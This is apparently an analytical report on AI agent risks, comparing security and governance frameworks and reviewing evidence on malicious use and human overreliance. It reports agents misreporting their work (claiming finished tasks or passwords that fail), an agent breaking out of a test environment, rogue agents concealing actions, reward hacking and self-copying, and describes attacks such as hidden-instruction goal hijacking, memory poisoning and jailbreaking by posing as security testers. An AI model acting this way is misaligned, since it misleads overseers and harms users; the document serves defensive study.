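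PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, an article in the marketing trade press, names three of the threats that the UC Berkeley profile treats as distinct to agents: unsupervised execution, reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want) and self-proliferation, in which a system copies itself. The first is a way of running an agent, the second is a behaviour and the third is a possible capability. The article describes the profile as a mandate for accountability, although a university centre can only make recommendations.

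### Points of attack

The best-known security list for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025. Many companies already use OWASP's guidance on software security. The Top 10 is for people who build, defend or decide whether to use agent systems. The list below gives its ten entries and, in brackets, the incidents that the project's leaders cited at its launch.

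1. Agent goal hijack: hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose (EchoLeak).
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively (Amazon Q).
3. Identity and privilege abuse: leaked or inherited credentials let the agent do more than it should.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: somebody has tampered with a component, such as a plug-in or a server that supplies tools (the GitHub MCP exploit).
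5. Unexpected code execution: ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code (AutoGPT).
6. Memory and context poisoning: false information in the agent's memory distorts later decisions (an attack on Gemini's memory).
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages mislead other agents.
8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected systems.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful.
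10. Rogue agents: the agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account (Replit).

Entries 1 to 6 cover the routes into an agent: the text it reads, its tools, its credentials, its suppliers, the code it runs and its memory. Mondaq's Chinese legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* illustrates the entry on identity with an administrator's agent that keeps login credentials in its memory and is persuaded by an ordinary user to create an unauthorised account. The entry on rogue agents differs from the others because an agent can go rogue without an attacker.

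The project leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that their team had been publishing guidance on agents since February 2025, including a taxonomy of threats. The team released an early draft of the Top 10 and received thousands of comments. The expert review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents and so gains when customers worry about them.

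Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these are "not theoretical risks", but their launch article names incidents for only six of the ten entries. It names none for identity abuse, messages between agents, cascading failures or exploited trust. One of the incidents, EchoLeak, was a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers found and reported before any known attack. It is good evidence that hidden instructions can extract company data, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

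Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States use five broader classes of risk in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) has the same classes. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggests that organisations consider whether they could drop a low-value task instead of automating it.

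Each class comes with an invented scenario:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. A procurement agent can reach finance systems and contracts, so an attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to it can alter contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices during set-up. A customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts, and an attacker uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts through a scheduling add-on.
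- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and clear the firewall logs, and it does both.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and the outside world. Agents hand one another vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources, and then accept one another's invented results.
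- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace a decision. Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which of them made the mistake.

The classes overlap even in these examples. The procurement and customer support scenarios are nearly the same, with an attacker taking over a minor add-on and gaining far too much access. The agent that clears the firewall logs followed an instruction. The fault was that it had such broad permissions and took orders from someone outside the privileged IT group, which sounds like a privilege risk. The agencies also put invented answers under accountability, where few people would look for them.

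### Where a risk begins

China's framework covers all AI and not only agents. TC260, the national committee for cyber security standards, released TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the third edition in three years. It separates risks by where they begin:

- Inherent risks lie in the technology itself: its models, algorithms, data, and the computers and software it runs on.
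- Application risks arise when people use AI as a tool, including when they misuse it.
- Secondary risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control. The English contents page also calls them derivative risks.

The inherent risks include familiar problems such as invented answers, bias and tampered training data, as well as the possibility that another country will cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, singles out the supply risk. It argues that American policymakers worry about technology escaping human control, while Chinese policymakers worry about it escaping the order of state and society. Including the supply risk also reflects a choice by the list's author about whose losses to count.

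Agents have their own heading in version 3.0, under application risks, next to a heading for robots. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Earlier digital systems mostly carried the physical world into the virtual one, he argued, whereas what an agent does online can now spill out into physical life. The heading has four entries:

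1. Identity and permission abuse, such as stolen credentials or excessive authority.
2. Reasoning and planning, where the agent misunderstands its task, strays from it or pursues an attacker's goal.
3. Tool use, including tools that an attacker has hijacked or poisoned.
4. Memory, which may be false, polluted or stolen.

These follow the parts of an agent, much as IMDA's list of causes does, and OWASP has an equivalent for each of them.

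The division by origin works less well for agents that exceed their instructions. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to finish its task fits three of TC260's risks: an inherent risk (models that depart from expected behaviour), an agent risk (plans that go astray) and a cyber security risk (agents that attack systems while pursuing a legitimate goal). To choose among them, an investigator would have to decide whether the model was flawed or the deployer had given it too much freedom, and both are often true.

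An appendix on agents is instead organised around the agent's life cycle. According to OhmyNews, organisations should give each agent a unique identity and minimal access, obtain human approval for high-risk operations and, when they retire the agent, cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. The commentary compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure, which would make sense even to administrators unfamiliar with threats such as memory poisoning.

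The intended readers are also more varied than those of the other frameworks. TC260 has separate guidelines for model developers, application developers, application operators and users. Wen told CCTV News that regulators could also use the document as a yardstick when supervising companies, even though it is not binding. A company in China may therefore have more reason to follow its headings than the document's legal status suggests.

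### Coverage of the five risks

The table shows how fully the four frameworks with lists detailed enough to rate cover the five risks that Chan and colleagues described in 2024. It leaves out the Berkeley profile because the three threats named in press coverage are too few to judge it by. "Full" means that the risk has its own heading or group of entries. "Partial" means that the framework covers one part of the risk or mentions it under another heading.

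| Risk in the 2024 list | IMDA | OWASP | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | None: attackers appear only as a cause of other harms | Partial: users who abuse an agent's access | Partial: the insider who has logs deleted | Full: people who use AI for cyberattacks |
| Overreliance and disempowerment | Partial: under duties, but not among the five outcomes | Partial: when an agent misleads a person | Partial: a warning about error-prone agents in critical roles | Partial: emotional dependence on robots |
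| Delayed and diffuse impacts | Partial: lost skills and price collusion | Partial: poisoned memory that takes effect later | Partial: excess access that hides an attack | Partial: effects on society, culture and the environment |
| Multi-agent risks | Full: conflict, collusion and miscoordination | Full: forged messages and cascading failures | Full: structural risks | Partial: groups of robots |
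| Sub-agents | Partial: agent sprawl | Partial: inherited credentials | Partial: chains of delegation that operators cannot see | None among the four agent risks |

These ratings involve judgement, and the row on malicious use depends heavily on whether hijacking counts as such use. Chan and colleagues did not count it, but every framework in the table covers hijacking, so counting it would change most of that row to "full".

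Coverage of multi-agent risks has grown the most since 2024. Few of the frameworks in the MIT repository mention them, while all four of these do, at least for robots. Sub-agents have received less attention. The closest match is a remark by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that agents may start sub-agents or pass tasks along in ways that operators can't always see. That is almost exactly the problem Chan and colleagues raised, but the remark appears in a passage on why agents are hard to audit.

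### The case for each approach

A list of risks arranged by point of attack helps a security engineer decide where to put controls, because each entry leads to something the engineer can inspect, such as which plug-ins the agent uses, who supplied them and which credentials the agent holds. The eventual harm is a poor guide to where controls should go, since one stolen credential might lead to either a leaked file or a false payment.

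Such a list also fits the way security teams already work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents run on ordinary software and hardware and face many of the same threats as other IT systems.

The approach can miss harm done by a secure agent. An agent that screens job applicants might resist every attack on OWASP's list and still turn down qualified women. Neither OWASP nor the six agencies have a heading for such bias, but IMDA lists biased or unfair actions as one of its five outcomes.

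Outcome lists suit people who must approve a deployment or answer for it afterwards. A hospital board can judge how bad a wrong prescription would be without knowing how somebody might corrupt an agent's memory. The headings also stay useful for longer, because new methods of attack lead to the same few kinds of loss. But they give little help in choosing a remedy, which is why IMDA needs its other lists. After a data breach, for example, the remedy might be tighter permissions, a better filter on incoming text or a different task for the agent.

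Lists that group risks by who is responsible settle who has to act next, which is useful in cases like the plane ticket that Shavit and colleagues described. But a person can formally meet a duty without serving its purpose, as the clerk did when he approved invoices in batches.

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, divides risks by what an agent can do. Baseline risks apply to every agent, while others apply only to agents with a particular capability. An organisation with hundreds of agents could work out the relevant risks for each one from a short description of its abilities, without starting a new assessment every time.

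Agreement between the frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them draw on others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material for working out how an attack might unfold, and IMDA refers readers to OWASP for a fuller account of security threats. All three list excessive permissions as a danger, and they may well be right, but their agreement partly reflects a shared source.

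### Where overreliance and delay drop out

In the invented invoice agent example, all four frameworks in the table cover the hidden white text. OWASP classifies it as goal hijack, TC260 as a planning risk and the six agencies as a behaviour risk, while IMDA would record the payments as erroneous or unauthorised actions. The clerk's one-click approval of those payments is much harder to classify.

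OWASP's entry on exploited trust covers agents that persuade people, but not people who have grown used to a reliable agent. Mondaq gives an example close to the invoice case, in which a compromised finance assistant recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice and a manager approves it because the explanation is convincing. But the clerk in the invoice case approved payments out of habit, without being persuaded. MDDI describes this tendency, called automation bias, as over-trusting an automated system that has performed reliably in the past.

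The guidance from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, has no category for human approvers who become tired or too trusting. Its closest warning is about model errors when agents fill critical roles that demand consistent accuracy. Approver fatigue and excessive trust belong on a list of security risks because the guidance relies on human approval to stop agents from taking high-impact actions. An attacker who knows this could wait until the approver has stopped reading the requests.

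IMDA does better, warning that asking people to watch agents continuously can lead to automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because there are so many. Version 1.5 also has more on the loss of tradecraft, the working skills that employees lose when agents take over their tasks. Neither problem is among the five outcomes, which is understandable, since a clerk's inattention does no harm until a bad invoice arrives. But the five outcomes look more like a risk register than the rest of the framework does, and a company that copies only them will leave out both problems.

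None of the agent lists sorts risks by time, so delay isn't a category, though some entries involve it. Mondaq describes an attacker who repeatedly feeds false fares to an AI travel agent, which later approves bookings at the wrong price. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attack takes longer to find because the logs look legitimate. An attacker planned the harm in both cases. Chan and colleagues imagined a case with no attacker, in which a hiring agent's bias might stay hidden for years. IMDA's heading for unfair actions would cover that bias but doesn't show that it could take years to notice.

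Diffuse harms are also difficult because most of these frameworks address one organisation at a time. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different companies that observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones, without any instruction to collude. Each company sees only a healthy profit, so it is unlikely to record the harm to its customers in its risk register.

TC260 wrote its framework partly for the state, which can take a wider view, and its secondary risks include harms to society as a whole. In an earlier version, these included students losing their creativity by relying too much on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 3.0 still lists the secondary risks separately from the four agent risks, so a company that reads only the agent entries would miss them.

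## Malicious use

Stealing a company's records means choosing a target, finding and exploiting a weakness in its systems, searching the network for anything valuable and copying it out without alerting anyone. That used to take several people with different skills, or one very skilled person with a lot of time. With a chatbot, a person still has to act on the advice and decide what comes next. Chan and colleagues feared that an agent would carry out all of these steps, so that a harmful project would need less skill, less time and fewer people.

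AI agents could help malicious experts work faster, let amateurs do what only experts could do before, or run very persuasive influence campaigns. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Chan and colleagues were most concerned about amateurs, though they also mentioned influence campaigns. Most of the evidence since then concerns the time and staff that malicious operations need.

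### Misuse and hijacking

An agent is misused when the person instructing it intends harm, and hijacked when an outsider takes control of it to cause harm, often to the agent's user. Neither category includes harm that no person intended.

Frameworks often merge deliberate misuse by a user with the hijacking of a user's agent by someone else, but the two need different defences. Asking the user to approve each risky action can stop a hijacked agent, because the user doesn't want the harm. It does nothing against misuse, because the criminal is the one giving approval. Identity checks may expose a criminal who opens an account under a false name, but they don't stop hijacking, because the agent's user is legitimate and will pass them.

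As the invoice case showed, Chan and colleagues mention attacks on agents only as a cause of malfunction, under overreliance. That makes sense for a user who depends on the agent, since a malfunction harms them whether or not an attacker caused it. Security specialists start from the attacker, and OWASP ranks goal hijack first. A company that copies only Chan and colleagues' 2024 headings into its risk register may wrongly believe that "malicious use" covers planted instructions, while one that copies only OWASP's may give too little thought to misuse by its own staff and customers.

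News coverage also blurs the line between malicious use and hijacking. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* is about a case in which the attackers were the users. They lied to the model to get past its safety training, which is usually called jailbreaking, but nobody took over an agent working for someone else.

Some operations combine hijacking with misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hijacked an AI vendor's automated test environment by planting instructions that made it disclose the vendor's access keys for several companies' models. The criminal then used those keys to run further attacks on the vendor and others. Because these attacks ran on a stolen account, the activity appeared to come from the victim.

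### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case of misuse, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. After a ten-day investigation, it attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

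The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs for sub-agents, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for genuine security firms testing their clients' defences. The agents then surveyed networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took by its value to intelligence officers.

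People made the larger decisions, such as whether to move from scouting targets to attacking them and which data to keep. They made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter web summary. In one example from the full report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

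Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it published no method that outsiders could use to check this. The figure also doesn't measure skill, and choosing the targets and building the framework may have taken most of the expertise but little of the total effort. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The campaign is therefore decent evidence that agents let a capable team do more with fewer people, but weak evidence about what they let amateurs do.

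The agents also often overstated what they had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check the results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its own summary, replacing a claim of thousands of requests per second with one of thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

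Many security specialists doubted the account. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the account a marketing stunt, and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise. These traces, such as network addresses, let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun worked for a competitor, and Anthropic also had something to gain from the story. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate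 cyber attacks* reports that Anthropic had not explained how it linked the hackers to the Chinese government, and that the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement.

Beaumont's complaint is the most damaging, because without indicators outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of this. Tentler's is easier to answer, because although the attackers did get bad results, someone who tries thirty targets can tolerate an agent that fails at most of them, unlike an ordinary user with a single job to finish.

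### The threat reports of 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Multiplying them, as risk formulas usually do, would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

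The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures don't measure how common misuse is among all users.

Their data support the whole-chain mechanism less than the headline figure might suggest. About 69% of the accounts used the model to develop attack tools, mostly malware, which is preparation. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one computer to others in the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It differed from them because its agents joined the techniques together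 and carried them out.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and has more cases in which agents did most of the work. Agents did nearly all the work when a suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code in place of software engineers. One wrote guidance software for a rocket, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask why it had failed. Fraudsters in China built more than 20 dating apps on which at least 25,000 people talked to AI personas they believed were human.

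The weapons developers in the report already had the hardware and expertise, so the agents saved them labour. The case that comes closest to showing that agents can make up for missing skill is that of a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Anthropic argues that campaigns of this kind would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That may be true, but it's hard to know how much this person could have done without the agents.

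The report presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse. They also come from a single developer, which sees little of how people use other developers' models. Anthropic published web domains and a network address for the dating apps, which partly answers the complaint critics made in 2025.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available test of anything close to Chan and colleagues' gravest case, amateurs making a biological weapon. The randomised trial ran between June and August 2025 and gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet but no language models, and 77 to use both. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and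 OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that the models made people worse.

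The trial doesn't show that the models were useless either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the team estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

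Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and a video of someone doing the work can convey it better than text. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the assembly task, and beginners could not easily spot these errors.

The trial tested chat models from mid-2025, several generations behind current ones. The models only gave advice and participants did all the physical work, so the trial provides little evidence about agents that carry out the steps themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with models, again mostly from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert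 scores. The study had only 57 participants, but the gap between novices with and without models was large.

In many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help, apparently because the novices did not make full use of the models' abilities. If that holds more widely, removing the person would make computer-based misuse more effective, while laboratory work would still need a person's hands or automated equipment. This probably helps explain why the documented cases in which agents did most of the work involve hacking and fraud. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been unable to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biology, and that it could no longer offer the same assurance about its newest ones.

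### Recognising misuse

Misuse can be harder to recognise than an operational failure such as deleting a live database, because the agent often appears to be doing its job well. The tasks GTG-1002 assigned were ordinary security work, and its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, described in Anthropic's 2026 report, asked for supplier searches, price requests and tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, and only the whole series showed that he was routing goods through other countries to avoid European export controls. On the dating apps, the instructions to the model read like those of any companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the operators were marketing the personas as real people.

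Recognising these cases therefore requires someone who can see many steps together, often across sessions and accounts. The Yemeni cell split its work between sessions to make this harder. Looking for heavy or technically varied use is not enough, because Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often seemed ordinary on both counts.

Knowing who is asking also helps providers identify malicious use. Anthropic describes a grant application that proposed finding genes that help viruses in the smallpox family evade the immune system. The findings would be equally useful for weakening a virus or strengthening one, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which is intended. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. It concluded that providers need to verify accounts and institutions, keep some usage data and offer the most sensitive abilities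 only to approved users.

People who misuse models work hard to hide their identities. The account behind the grant application belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Another reseller used a service that keeps no data and, when Claude refused a request, passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned that reseller's accounts, but the reseller returned within days. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that enforcers would need ways to identify harmful users, but the identifiers and logs they proposed raise privacy problems. Stricter checks also burden honest researchers, who must prove who they are and let a company keep records of unpublished work.

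A company that runs an agent for its own staff knows who the users are, but it still has to consider their requests together. In the cyber agencies' hypothetical insider example, the request to install a security update was normal on its own, but suspicious when combined with the order to clear the firewall logs.

### Tools that already existed

Sceptics argue that agents add little because the means to cause these harms already existed. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source security tools that anyone can download. Beaumont remarked that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that defenders also know those tools well. Heise mentions Hexstrike, which lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools but still needs a good deal of human expertise. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people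 with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as people with models.

The usual argument is that agents matter because of scale, since attack tools were already easy to get but few people could run them against many targets at once. One criminal who stole an AI vendor's keys tried similar techniques on about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. Personas on a group of dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, which would otherwise have taken a very large staff. The operators still needed about one real person for every three personas, to handle video calls and make the apps look genuine.

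Familiar defences may hold up less well than sceptics expect. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite the malware until the products no longer did. When defenders blocked a known tool, attackers used to have to spend time building another, but agents can now do much of that work.

I think the sceptics are mostly right that these are old kinds of harm, but the number of victims also matters, and nobody has measured how far agents have raised it. Romance fraud and mass scanning for weak systems were common before agents, and some of these groups would have found victims anyway. Anthropic estimates how much AI helped by comparing each operation with the company's own judgement of what the same people could have done without it. A better estimate would need counts of attacks on similar organisations over several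 years, with and without agents. Threat reports can't supply those counts because they start from the accounts that somebody caught.

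## Overreliance

Unlike malicious use, overreliance can do harm even when everyone involved wants the work done properly.

A person overrelies on an agent when they accept its output, or let it act unchecked, more often than its record on that kind of task justifies. The acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. An agent that gets one case in a hundred wrong is good enough to sort newsletters, but few people should let it pay their suppliers without review.

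An institution overrelies on an agent when it organises its work around one that isn't reliable enough for the role, and so can't notice failures in time or carry on without it. This can happen even if every employee is conscientious. If a bank has only two people to review ten thousand loan decisions a week, they can't check each one closely. By contrast, one inattentive clerk does limited damage in a company that checks its accounts every Friday.

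### How dependence builds up

Overreliance usually starts with people trying to save time or effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 80% said they used them to finish tasks faster. When they chose to work without an agent, the most common reason (59%) was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. An agent's reliability affects this choice because correcting its errors takes time, but people who compare speeds will count only the errors they notice.

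People then check the agent's work less, because checking takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. An agent's output can also grow much faster than the number of people able to read it. In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

Some errors that get through are obvious, such as a program that crashes, but others stay hidden because the user doesn't know enough to see them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed in ways that didn't show. In a preliminary study with 12 people, the same researchers found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. Among Wu's developers, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said agents often claimed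 to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

The expertise that matters seems to be knowledge of the problem. In an analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that success depended on how well people understood the problem, whether or not they had trained as programmers, and that people with intermediate knowledge did almost as well as experts. This is encouraging for a clerk who knows the company's suppliers, but less so for someone who gives an agent a legal claim because they can't afford a lawyer.

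The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes operators' skills four decades before today's agents, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the system and, if it fails, to take over or call somebody more experienced. Taking over requires enough manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. That skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so the job demands more skill than it did before automation, from somebody who has had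 less practice.

Bainbridge's evidence on fading skills concerned the fine timing of manual control, so it applies to reading contracts or invoices only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, but recent studies of agents mostly measure what people approve and seldom what they can still do unaided. La Malfa and colleagues generated many scenarios of fading skills, but these don't fill that gap because a language model wrote them. Some developers act as if the danger were real, and 51% of Wu's respondents work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

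By this point, the agent has become hard to stop. Chan and colleagues noted that stopping it would disrupt connected processes and give competitors an advantage, and the company may also have lost the skilled staff who could replace it. Prices can also change after the alternative has gone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Each developer's output of code changes rose only about 1.7-fold, so the cost of the tool per change rose more than tenfold. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. Spending of $856 a month is still small beside a programmer's salary, so the company had no obvious reason to stop, but stopping would have been much harder than a year earlier.

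### The two measures

Researchers measure reliance with two rates. The overreliance rate is the share of an agent's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. Neither is very useful alone, because someone who rejects every output has an overreliance rate of zero.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer stops 10 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones.

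| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 930 | 40 |
| Reviewer stops | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 950 | 50 |

The reviewer accepts 40 of the agent's 50 errors, so overreliance is 80%. The reviewer also stops 20 of the 950 correct decisions, so underreliance is about 2.1%. If the reviewer corrects the other 10 errors and each wrongly stopped decision counts as a new error, the reviewed result is right in 940 of 1,000 cases, or 94%, compared with 95% for the agent alone.

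The reviewer made the result slightly worse because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small share of mistakes among the right ones can outweigh a larger share of catches among the wrong ones. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *a* the overreliance rate and *r* the underreliance rate. The reviewed accuracy is 1 − *ea* − (1 − *e*)*r*, which beats the agent's own accuracy of 1 − *e* only if

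*e*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *e*)*r*.

In the example, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer rejects fewer than about 1.05% of correct decisions. Adding accuracy becomes harder for a reviewer as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer still accepted 80% of errors, the limit would be about 0.2%.

The reviewer may still be worth keeping, because accuracy gives all errors equal weight. For the invoice agent, wrongly holding a payment leads to a phone call, while wrongly making one costs £380. Leaving aside wages, the reviewer in the example does more good than harm whenever a missed error costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. People also contribute things this calculation leaves out, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) mentions the user's context, preferences and ability to adapt when requirements change.

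Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so experimenters plant errors, and researchers studying real workplaces use indirect signs, such as how often people reviewed the work.

### Approving without reading

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of overreliance, because most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval.

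To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a mock environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, an overreliance rate of about 86%. The post does not report how often testers refused safe commands.

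About 17% of testers refused a planted command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, a rate of 13.6% in a sample of 1,053 is far too low for a modest bias to explain.

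The wording of approval requests may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. These reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often careless approval does no harm.

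People push back on requests they can understand. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Users may reject a plan out of preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among the developers in Wu's survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that reads a password file or deletes a database may leave no trace in the code for a reviewer to find. But developers who inspected the exact lines that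 had changed were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers, and they can't show cause and effect, but they give some reason to doubt that a warning in a training course will change much.

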